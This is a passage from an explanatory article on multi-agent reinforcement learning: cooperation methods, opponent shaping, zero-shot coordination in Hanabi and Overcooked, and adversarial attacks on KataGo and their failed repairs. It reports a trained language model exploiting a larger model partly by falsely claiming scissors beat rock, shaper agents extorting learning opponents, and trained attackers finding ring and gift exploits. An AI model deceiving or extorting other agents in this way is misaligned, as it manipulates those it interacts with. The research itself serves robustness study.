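| Advantage Alignment with greedy | 82.0 and 86.5 | 26.2 and 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment with cooperative | 134 and 102.7 | 44.9 and 37.1 |
| Cooperative with greedy | 68.3 and 141.7 | 17.5 and 50.6 |

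Advantage Alignment recovered much of the return that agents lose by playing greedily, and gave up very little to greedy opponents. In the prisoner's dilemma, its agents cooperated with each other almost all the time and lost only the first round to a constant defector. They took more than an equal share from agents that always cooperate. The update allows this because the agent still maximises its own return.

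The averages don't show how much the runs differed. In each of the splitting games, two of the eight seeds produced greedy agents. If those two earned 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six must have averaged about 46 out of a possible 50. The method usually works well but sometimes fails, so anyone using it should train several agents and test each one.

Piche and colleagues also trained opponents to exploit particular agents, a harder test than a match against a fixed greedy player. In Trust-and-Split, a Qwen model learned to beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, after about 50 training steps. It did this partly by claiming that scissors beat rock, which the larger model accepted. A similar opponent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano in a single run. But opponents trained against frozen Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate.

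That is good evidence of robustness, but the contrast with gpt-oss-120b is not quite fair, since that model had no training on this game. As a simpler baseline, the researchers prompted an untrained Qwen model to play tit-for-tat. This worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games. Because the games had a fixed length of ten rounds, an agent could in principle count the rounds and defect in the last one without punishment. The researchers found no difference when they trained with games of random length.

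Removing the alignment term brought back greedy play in all three games, even with a buffer of past opponents. In Split No-Comm, the term also failed without that buffer. The agents turn greedy if the term's strength $\beta$ is too small, but if it is too large they can learn to hurt themselves, because making both advantages negative raises their product. With the same settings, the method did not transfer to Olmo3 7B, a model from another family, and all three runs broke down into malformed text.

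Training also requires access to the other player's rewards, though the finished agent does not. A laboratory that trains both agents has this access, but rival companies are unlikely to give it to each other.

### Rewarding the sum of payoffs

A much simpler remedy is to give both agents the sum of their payoffs as a reward, which turns the dilemma into a common-interest game. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the sum is $2 + 3p + 3q - 2pq$, and its gradient with respect to $p$ is

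$$3 - 2q$$

This is always positive, so both agents learn to cooperate. In Trust-and-Split, summing the rewards produced the best joint result in the table, 49.9 for each agent. This method requires no repetition, memory or model of the other player.

The same formula also shows the drawback. The push towards cooperation is strongest when $q = 0$, meaning against a player who always defects. Cooperating with a defector yields a total of 5 instead of 2, and the agent's objective doesn't take into account that the other player gets all of it. More training against defectors would therefore not teach the agent to protect itself, since cooperating is already the best choice by that objective.

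The cooperative agents in Trust-and-Split earned 17.5 against greedy ones, less than the 27.5 they would have earned by being greedy. An agent that asked for every coin when it had the better hand and none when it had the worse would have averaged 25, so these agents must also have given away coins that they valued more than their opponents did. Duque and colleagues had found the same weakness in small networks, where agents trained on summed reward kept cooperating with greedy opponents in a negotiation game.

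Giving the other player's payoff less weight doesn't help. With weight $w$, the gradient becomes

$$-(1+q) + w(4-q)$$

The agent cooperates with a constant defector if $w$ is above 1/4, but with a constant cooperator only if $w$ is above 2/3. Between those values, it rewards defectors and exploits cooperators, which is the reverse of tit-for-tat. Any fixed weight has this problem in some form because it doesn't depend on how the other player has behaved. Advantage Alignment can be seen as using a weight that changes with experience and turns negative after the other player has treated the agent badly.

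Summing the agents' rewards is reasonable when one designer controls every agent and no outsider can join. If the agents may meet someone with different goals, they need a way to withdraw cooperation.

### Shaping for one side's benefit

An agent that can steer another's learning towards cooperation can also steer it towards submission. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) introduced ShapeLLM, which trains a language model, the shaper, to influence an opponent that is still learning. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model. They played five episodes of 20 rounds, and the opponent updated its policy after each episode. The shaper updated only after all five, on its total reward, so it could learn which early moves led the opponent to play in ways that earned the shaper more reward later. The shaper's prompt included a running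 count of how often each outcome had occurred, but it had no access to the opponent's weights.

The prisoner's dilemma in this study pays 4 instead of 5 for defecting against a cooperator. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
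| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | -0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the opponent cooperated in nearly every round while the shaper defected. This is not an equilibrium, because the opponent could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. It may have kept cooperating because softmax policies are slow to increase the probability of an action they rarely take. A longer memory doesn't explain the shaper's success, since both players still ended up defecting when an ordinary learner was given a count of the outcomes in the current episode.

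Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where their interests largely agree. In the prisoner's dilemma, who benefits depends on the shaper's reward. Shaping produced mutual cooperation when the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for that outcome from 3 to 6. They considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of payoffs instead, but this shifted the equilibrium to one in which the shaper cooperates and its opponent defects.

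Lee and colleagues found that the same agent could exploit an independent learner and cooperate with copies of itself. They trained a network to serve as the learning rule, adjusting the agent's policy after every match. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, the agent averaged 3.96 a round against an independent learner, which earned 0.90. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 93% of rounds and the agent in 16%. When the researchers replayed the matches with the agent using its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in 14% of rounds, so the changes in the agent's policy over time had drawn the learner into cooperating. Against copies of itself, the agent cooperated in 93% of rounds.

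Meulemans and colleagues offer an explanation for why shapers exploit learners but cooperate with each other. A shaper does best against an independent learner by extorting it, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking most of the gains. When two agents try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and neither can take the larger share for long. The theory predicts that agents will learn to cooperate in a population that contains both independent learners and shapers. Lee and colleagues reproduced the paper's one-sided shaping but not its mixed-population results, again without released code.

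Better support comes from *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), where changing the partners led ordinary independent reinforcement learning agents to cooperate. The agents could remember a whole game of 100 rounds. They played half of their games against another learning agent and half against simple players with randomly chosen responses to the previous round. They weren't told which kind of partner they faced, so they had to work it out during play and adapt. Adapting made them open to extortion within a single game, and the resulting mutual pressure led them to cooperate. The result held for two learning algorithms, with ten seeds each.

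The agents learned to defect when the researchers removed the simple players or told the agents whom they were facing. Piche and colleagues' buffer of past opponents did not produce cooperation by itself either, probably because it filled with greedy copies, which give an agent no reason to find out whether its partner will reciprocate.

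## When partners learn conventions that strangers do not share

Agents that all receive the same reward can still fail to cooperate, because partners that train together may learn a convention that a stranger doesn't share.

### A matching game

Suppose that the players in the matching game choose from four meeting points, A to D, and each receive 1 for a match. In self-play, going to point $a$ earns an average of $\pi(a)$, the probability that the other copy of the policy goes there too. The softmax gradient therefore gives each point's score a push of

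$$\pi(a)\left[\pi(a) - \sum_b \pi(b)^2\right]$$

If the random starting weights give A a probability of 28% and the others 24% each, the squared probabilities sum to 0.251. A gets a push of about 0.008 and the others about -0.003, so A's lead grows until the policy always chooses it. A different random seed might have given C the lead.

Suppose that four separate training runs settle on A, C, A and D. These are the scores when agents from each run play together:

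| Agent from | With run 1 (A) | With run 2 (C) | With run 3 (A) | With run 4 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (A) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 2 (C) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Run 3 (A) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run 4 (D) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 1. The other twelve cells hold the cross-play scores, which average 0.17. Over many runs, the cross-play average would approach 0.25, because two runs that each pick a point at random agree a quarter of the time.

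Lanctot and colleagues built the same kind of matrix for their laser tag agents in 2017 and called the effect joint-policy correlation. If $\bar D$ is the average of the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average of the other cells, the proportion of the score lost with strangers is

$$R = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}$$

In the table above, $R$ is 0.83. On the easiest laser tag map, the total fell 34%, from 30.4 with familiar opponents to 20.0 with others. The loss was only 0.3% in a game about gathering apples and 2.2% in one where both agents had to reach their destinations, probably because neither game needed a shared habit. Laser tag is an imperfect example of failed cooperation, since its players compete for points and a lower total means fewer hits, but it shows how much an agent's results can depend on a familiar opponent.

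### Removing arbitrary symmetries

Hanabi gives agents many more opportunities to invent conventions. The players build a stack of cards in each of five colours, in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can't see their own cards, so they rely on a limited supply of hints, each identifying every card of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Agents learn to give these hints extra meanings. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card". A separately trained partner took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

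Their remedy, Other-Play, makes such conventions useless during training:

1. List the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways to reorder the five colours.
2. At the start of each training game, pick a relabelling at random and apply it to everything one player sees and does.
3. Train as in ordinary self-play.

An agent can no longer give blue a private meaning, because its partner may see the blue cards as red.

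Other-Play doesn't help in the four-point game, where the points are all equivalent and no policy can average more than 0.25 with a stranger. It needs some option that stands out. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with ten levers. Two players score only if they pull the same lever, and nine of the levers pay 1 while the tenth pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, which earns 1 with a familiar partner but an average of 1/9, or 0.11, with a stranger. Under Other-Play, an agent that gives the nine levers a total probability of $p$ averages

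$$\frac{p^2}{9} + 0.9(1-p)^2$$

This is highest at $p = 0$, so the best policy always pulls the tenth lever and earns 0.9 with any partner trained the same way. The expression has a second, much lower peak at $p = 1$, and a learner that starts with less than about 11% on the tenth lever would move towards that peak instead. Hu and colleagues' agents found the tenth lever.

In the Hanabi experiments, 12 agents were trained with each method, using three seeds for each of four network designs. Some agents were also trained to predict whether each of their own cards was playable.

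| Training method | Score with own partner | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they do not reveal the enormous differences in cross-play. Card prediction helped slightly more than Other-Play, probably because it ties hints to facts about the cards.

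Reordering the colours doesn't remove every convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works however the colours are reordered. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that Other-Play agents tend to hint a card's rank to signal that it is safe to play.

Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds, so good cross-play did not guarantee good play with people. The two agents' training also differed in other ways, so Other-Play may not explain the whole gap.

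### Training with a pool of partners

Much of the research on human partners uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks in a shared kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it for a shared reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing, trained a network to imitate them, and then trained an agent with that network as its partner. They then had 60 people each play in five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the new agent outscored agents trained only with other agents, and in the other two it roughly matched the better of them.

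In one kitchen, the self-play agent failed by using only the top pot and waiting for its soup while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk in the same direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way.

Fictitious Co-Play avoids the need for human recordings. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained it in three steps:

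1. Train 32 agents by self-play from different random seeds.
2. Keep three copies of each: one untrained, one from when it reached half its final score, and one fully trained.
3. Freeze all 96 copies and train a new agent with partners drawn from them at random.

The seeds are meant to supply different conventions, and the copies supply different levels of skill without extra training. When the training pool held only fully trained copies, the new agent's team made 4.7 deliveries with a partner that imitated people and 1.0 with a partner that hadn't learned to play. Including less trained copies raised these figures to 10.6 and 8.6.

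In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soup, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained by Carroll and colleagues' method. That last agent was at a disadvantage because Strouse and colleagues recorded five human games per kitchen and used half of the data to train its partner, whereas Carroll and colleagues had recorded about 16.

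Training with a pool of partners helps in Overcooked because a cook can watch its partner and adapt, but the lever game gives an agent nothing to watch. No self-play partner would pull the tenth lever, so an agent trained with a pool of them would never learn to pull it either. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of agents in Hanabi, but this didn't produce good cross-play.

The pool may also lack partners with human preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who only wants to cook tomato soup. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless.

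### Why random seeds may add little variety

*POPGEN* (Teiletche, Ryu et al., 2026) measures how many conventions a pool of self-play agents contains. One of its tasks is close to the matching game above. Two agents must meet at one of four landmarks, but they can see each other move. The researchers trained five pools of four agents, each agent from its own seed. Only one pool covered all four landmarks, and in another all four agents went west. An agent trained with the all-west pool has no reason to watch where its partner is going.

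On average, a pool covered 2.8 landmarks. Chance alone would produce almost the same result. If every seed picks a landmark at random, $K$ seeds cover an average of

$$4\left[1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^K\right]$$

landmarks, which is 2.73 for four seeds. It would take 16 seeds to have a 95% chance of covering all four. A small pool can therefore be repetitive even if training has no bias towards one solution, and the problem grows with the number of possible conventions. Adding earlier checkpoints doesn't solve it, because an early copy of an agent that goes west is usually just a less skilled agent that goes west.

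The PopGen method deliberately varies the agent's training partners. A language model describes more ways to play the game than the pool needs, selects the best, and turns each into a program. A second model checks the program's play against its description, and a third suggests corrections until the two match or the attempts run out. The final agent trains with these programs, and it is paired more often with those it does badly with.

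Two of the rival methods also try to make partners different. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) rewards the pool for varied actions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) introduces CoMeDi, which adds partners one at a time and rewards each for scoring well with itself but badly with the most compatible existing partner. A new partner could get the bad score by recognising the other agent and playing badly on purpose, so CoMeDi also rewards it for playing well from positions the two have reached together. In a study with 25 people playing in one kitchen layout, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat the average score with an expert human partner.

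The table gives average scores with four scripted partners that none of the agents had trained with. The score with the worst of the four is in brackets.

| Task | Self-play pool | Fictitious Co-Play | MEP | CoMeDi | PopGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting at a landmark | 1.01 (0) | 0.93 (0) | 1.45 (0.62) | 1.56 (1.40) | 1.70 (1.41) |
| Collecting food | 0.81 (0.71) | 0.80 (0.73) | 0.72 (0.68) | 0.59 (0.49) | 0.87 (0.76) |
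| Hunting prey | 1.21 (1.04) | 1.27 (1.07) | 1.30 (0.98) | 1.02 (0.64) | 1.59 (1.33) |
| Overcooked | 63 (0) | 41 (0) | 34 (2) | 86 (11) | 121 (31) |

PopGen's lead is clearest in hunting and food collection. In the landmark task, its lead over CoMeDi is well within the variation between runs. In Overcooked, its higher average comes entirely from one partner, which fills and starts the pot but never serves. PopGen scored 341 with that partner, compared with CoMeDi's 81, but averaged only 47 with the other three, compared with CoMeDi's 88.

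Another weakness of the Overcooked comparison is that the 20 self-play agents behind two of the rival pools almost never delivered a soup, so they had not learned the whole task. Better-trained pools would have been a harder test.

Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct programs in the Overcooked pool. With one or two, every agent scored about zero with at least one new partner. Results improved with three or more, and average scores levelled off after four. The researchers have not yet tested PopGen with people.

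### Varying the environment

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that an agent trained in many different kitchens might have to learn more general habits, even in self-play. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that this is only partly true. They used a simple game where two agents must stop at the same one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with many goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both the positions and the partners were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had also trained with a pool of partners.

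The combined method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and saves early, middle and late copies of each. A new agent then trains with these frozen copies, also in random kitchens. As it plays, it must predict what the kitchen will look like next, which requires anticipating its partner's move.

This method has the strongest recent result in Overcooked played with people. In a study with 73 participants and two kitchens, it scored higher than five other methods, including Fictitious Co-Play, MEP and CoMeDi. It had not trained in either kitchen, while four of the other five had trained in both. Its pool of partners was less varied than CoMeDi's on a measure of how much partners' actions differ (0.30 against 0.43), so a more varied pool does not necessarily produce a better partner. Cross-play scores fell clearly without the prediction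 task, so some of the improvement came from that task.

### Staying close to human play

If an agent has to join people who already share conventions, another option is to start from records of how they play. The board game Diplomacy shows why this can be necessary. Seven players fight over a map of Europe and need temporary allies to make progress. One player can support another's attack, but only if their orders match exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to guess what the others will do.

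Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It averaged 78% of the points against leading human players in a two-player version of Diplomacy. The researchers then put single agents into seven-player games with six copies of another agent. An agent as good as the others would average 14.3% of the points.

| Single agent | Six copies of | Single agent's share |
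|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, which learned from human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another seed | 7.5% |
| Agent started from human play | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human play | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA and SearchBot each did badly among players with the other's habits, and DORA did badly even with a second version of itself. DORA was not simply the weaker player, because SearchBot would then have done well among six copies of DORA.

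The agent that began from human play used nearly the same learning method. It worked best when the network that proposes moves was not updated after learning from human games, and when training stopped early. This kept the agent near human play without an explicit penalty. But it succeeded among programs with human habits, and the researchers did not test it with people.

A later Diplomacy project penalized departures from human play, and Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) did the same for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*. They trained networks to imitate 101,096 two-player games from a website, then improved them by self-play with a penalty on the KL divergence from the imitation policy. For two networks, the share of games that scored zero fell from 11% and 18% to 0.1% or less. The improved networks still predicted a person's next move 63% of the time, down from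 66% and 71%.

The researchers use these networks as stand-ins for human partners in a public test. Entrants can train on only 1,858 of the two-player games.

| Method | Uses human games | Average score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | No | 21.04 |
| Training with an imitation partner | Yes | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | No | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | No | 13.91 |
| Self-play with a penalty for leaving human play | Yes | 12.76 |
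| Self-play | No | 10.16 |
| Imitation alone | Yes | 2.12 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if a fixed, known policy had chosen them, which keeps hints from acquiring arbitrary meanings. Agents trained with Other-Play had a median score of 19, far above their average, so they usually cooperated well but sometimes failed completely.

Regularising towards human play needs a lot of human data. The penalty worked well with 101,096 games but poorly with 1,858. The score from training with an imitation partner also rose, from 19.41 to 22.59 with the full set, which beat off-belief learning. The stand-ins for human players learned from a website whose players follow one family of conventions, so an agent that does well with them may still confuse people who learned Hanabi elsewhere.

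## When an opponent is trained to beat one particular agent

The strangers in the previous section caused failures by accident because they didn't share the agent's habits, whereas an attacker causes them deliberately. Under the security diagnosis, a collapsed agent is a fixed target with a weakness, and the question is how much effort someone would need to find and exploit it.

Nobody can play a game like Go perfectly, so every Go program has weaknesses. That is why the effort needed to exploit them matters. An opponent could also beat a program by being a better player, which would be little evidence of flaws in the loser. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for an attacker that beats the target but loses to players weaker than the target. Such an attacker, called an adversarial policy, wins by provoking errors and may otherwise play badly. They assumed that the attacker can run the target's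 network on any position but can't read its weights, and that the target doesn't learn during the attack. The assumption about weights is cautious for an open-source program like KataGo, whose weights anyone can download.

Adam Gleave and others introduced this kind of attack in 2020, against agents trained by self-play to control simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests. The attackers could often win by causing small changes in the target's movements. But those targets performed below human level, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Attacking KataGo, which plays Go at a superhuman level, was a way to test whether stronger agents have such weaknesses too.

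### How the attack on KataGo works

KataGo's network takes in a position, gives a probability to each move, and estimates who will win. Before each move, KataGo runs a search that uses the network to explore possible continuations. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions examined.

Wang and colleagues' attacker also combines a network with search, but it started from random weights and trained differently:

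1. It played only against frozen copies of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate its target.
2. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. An ordinary search would have assumed that KataGo plays like the attacker.
3. It began against an early checkpoint that did no search. Each time it won often enough, it moved on to a later checkpoint or one that searched more.

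A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the first attacker won by leading KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. It trained with 0.13% of the compute that KataGo had used, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. But when they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a much more serious weakness.

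In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The second attacker places a small group in an area that KataGo controls and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones connect into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties, while KataGo plays elsewhere as if the ring were safe. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until about one move before it loses the ring. In a game analysed on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker began its encirclement at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin until move 189.

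This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which would take KataGo more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The 72% figure has a standard error of about six percentage points, but more search clearly did not solve the problem.

Without further training, the attacker also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. An attacker that a novice can beat should have won almost no games against them, especially since its search was still predicting KataGo's replies instead of theirs.

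People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, an advantage that would normally make a professional almost certain to win. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs.

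### Why mixing strategies would not help

A Go player, unlike a poker player, doesn't need to randomise, because a fixed policy can be unbeatable.

To see why, suppose the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, so every game ends, and give White a fractional number of points for moving second, so no game is a draw. We can then work backwards from the final positions, each of which is a win for one side. A position is winning for the player to move if at least one move leaves the opponent in a losing position, and losing otherwise. (A "position" here includes the earlier positions that the players may not repeat.) Working back to the empty board shows that one of the two players can always win by following a fixed list of replies, even if the opponent has read the list.

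Nobody can calculate that list for a full board. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), KataGo's creator puts the largest fully solved board at 5 × 5 or possibly 5 × 6. The argument still shows that KataGo loses because it picks bad moves when it has a ring to defend, not because it is predictable. Choosing at random among bad moves would not help. Randomness could disrupt an opponent who had memorised a winning game, but the ring attack is a general plan that people can adapt to different programs.

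### Three definitions of robustness

Since no practical Go program is perfect, a repair needs a more modest goal. Tseng and colleagues propose three.

An agent is human-robust if it never makes a serious mistake that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. In a hypothetical test, an all-knowing observer chooses when a person takes over the agent's decisions. The agent fails if the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result without hindsight. KataGo clearly fails, because an amateur can almost always defend against the ring attack by capturing the small group inside the ring.

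Training-compute robustness is the cost of the cheapest successful attack:

$$C_p(\pi) = \min\{\text{compute to train } \pi' : \pi' \text{ beats } \pi \text{ in at least } 1-p \text{ of games}\}$$

The attacker $\pi'$ may use no more compute per move than the target $\pi$. For $p = 0.5$, $C_p$ is at most what it took to train the target, because a copy of the target would win half the games. Any successful attack sets an upper limit on $C_p$, but a failed attack does not set a lower limit, because a more efficient method might have worked.

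Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the target's win rate against an attacker rises as the target searches more. The baseline is how quickly its win rate rises against a copy of itself with a fixed search budget. If extra search helps less against the attacker than against the copy, the target can't easily correct its mistakes by searching longer.

### Training on known attack positions

KataGo's developers built the first defence. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon stopped winning.

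Retraining the attacker made the attack work again. Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games against a May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked networks with more than twice as much of this defensive training. They report that retraining raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute used for the defence. The retrained attacker still attacked rings and changed its method only slightly.

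They also found an unrelated weakness by starting from an early version of the attacker, saved before it had learned about rings. In this "gift attack", KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture a stone back, but the rule against repeating positions forbids it, and a group that had seemed dead survives. The attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits.

In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to its training. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then trained another ring attacker, which won 75% of games against the May network at 4,096 visits. They started from an existing attacker and trained it for a further 293 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor),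 or 0.7% of the compute used to train the May network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Even if each repair stops only the latest attack, repeated repairs might eventually leave no attacks that work. Tseng and colleagues tried this for nine rounds, starting from the original KataGo and the original ring attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The researchers then froze the new KataGo and retrained the attacker to beat it.

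KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker at 256 visits, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But the attacker from the ninth round, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

A stricter test used two attackers from outside the sequence, neither of which had played the intermediate versions of KataGo. One started from the early version that had not learned about rings, but still ended up attacking them. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the target's compute.

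The table lists the main results. "Total cost" is the compute used to train the attacker, including all its earlier versions, as a share of the compute used to train the target. "New training" covers only the compute added by the last attacker.

| Target | Attacker | Attacker's wins (target's visits) | Total cost | New training (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attacker | 97% (4,096), 72% (10 million) | 10% | 2,223 |
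| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attacker | 91% (512) | 6% | About 1,700 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 13% | 1,098 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 9% | 293 |
| After nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 26% | 1,005 |
| After nine rounds | Outside attacker, early start | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 5% | About 1,240 |
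| After nine rounds | Outside attacker, started from the original | 91% (512), 5% (4,096) | 9% | 211 |

(Wang and colleagues put the cost of the original attack at 14% of KataGo's compute. The 10% here uses Tseng and colleagues' higher estimate of what KataGo's training took.)

The defence also made KataGo a weaker player. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo won 66% of games against the version that had been through nine rounds, a gap of about 115 Elo points. A developer who checked only the win rate against attackers would have missed this.

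### Whether attacks became more expensive

The defences did make some attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, both outside attackers won almost no games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% of games against an undefended KataGo. The attacker with the early start improved steadily at first but stopped improving before it could win against that much search. One attacker against the December 2023 network built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that fewer variations still worked.

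This benefit did not appear at low search budgets. After 500 GPU-days, the attacker with the early start was winning more than 60% of games at 256 visits, sooner than the original attacker had learned to beat the original KataGo.

The percentages in the table also understate how much compute the attacks used relative to the defence. KataGo's total after nine rounds is 28,296 GPU-days, but 21,681 of those went into its ordinary training before the first round. The defence itself took about 6,600. The outside attacker's 1,401 GPU-days are 21% of that, instead of 5% of the total, so the attacker still has an advantage, but a much smaller one.

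Over the nine rounds of this defence, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train KataGo to resist them. A way to produce varied attackers with less compute would therefore make the defence much more practical.

### Replacing the network

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs used convolutional networks, in which most layers combine information only from neighbouring points on the board. Tseng and colleagues tested whether this design caused the vulnerability by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board in a single layer. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits.

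The original ring attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits without any retraining. A retrained version won 78% at 65,536 visits. Retraining took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the 563 spent on the transformer. The result shows that a network can have this weakness without convolution, though a much deeper transformer might avoid it.

A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has done better, though in a more limited test. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), this design lowered the original attacker's success rate from 70% to 24% in 24 games with ring patterns taken from Wang and colleagues' study. That attacker had trained against KataGo, so the result doesn't show how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo's own defences had reduced the original attacker's win rate even further,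 but they still failed once the researchers retrained the attacker.

### Why the weakness survives

David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 article about the attack. A convolutional network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works if the group is a line or has branches, but in a ring the totals can travel round and the network can count the same liberties again. A ring with six liberties might then seem to have 12, and look safe when it is about to die. When Wu edited positions to break the ring, KataGo judged them correctly, even if the group inside was still surrounded.

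Wu's explanation also depends on a lack of data. Wu estimated that rings large enough to matter appear in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games, so learning a better method would improve the network's results very little. The transformer's failure is evidence against the part of the explanation about convolution, but not the part about data, since the transformer also learned from self-play.

Self-play could keep such examples rare. If both copies misjudge a ring as safe, neither has reason to attack it, so rings rarely die in their games. This fits the finding that several programs trained this way share the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suggest that an agent trained with PSRO or the method behind DeepNash might discover the ring attack during training and learn to resist it, but they tested neither method.

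A lack of experience can't be the whole explanation, however. During the nine rounds, 18% of KataGo's games were against a ring attacker, yet new variations of the attack still beat it. The variations differed in the size and location of the ring and the shape of the stones inside. These differences are minor to a person, and anyone who knew how to stop one version could almost certainly stop them all. KataGo seems to have learned a separate answer to each version without learning the general idea.

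The attackers also varied less than one would expect from their number, because each one started from the one before. Training against many attackers with different origins might produce a more general defence.

Another suggestion in the 2023 discussion was that the attacker and defender could cycle through the same strategies. The attacker might move its ring to another corner, and KataGo would learn to defend that corner but forget how to defend the last one. This did not happen in the nine rounds. With at least 16 visits, KataGo could still beat every earlier attacker. Its training data still included games from every previous round, which probably helped.

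Narrow self-play therefore more likely explains why the weakness arose, while poor generalisation more likely explains why repairs keep failing. If so, adding a few examples of each new attack to the training data will keep protecting KataGo from known attackers but not from new ones.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

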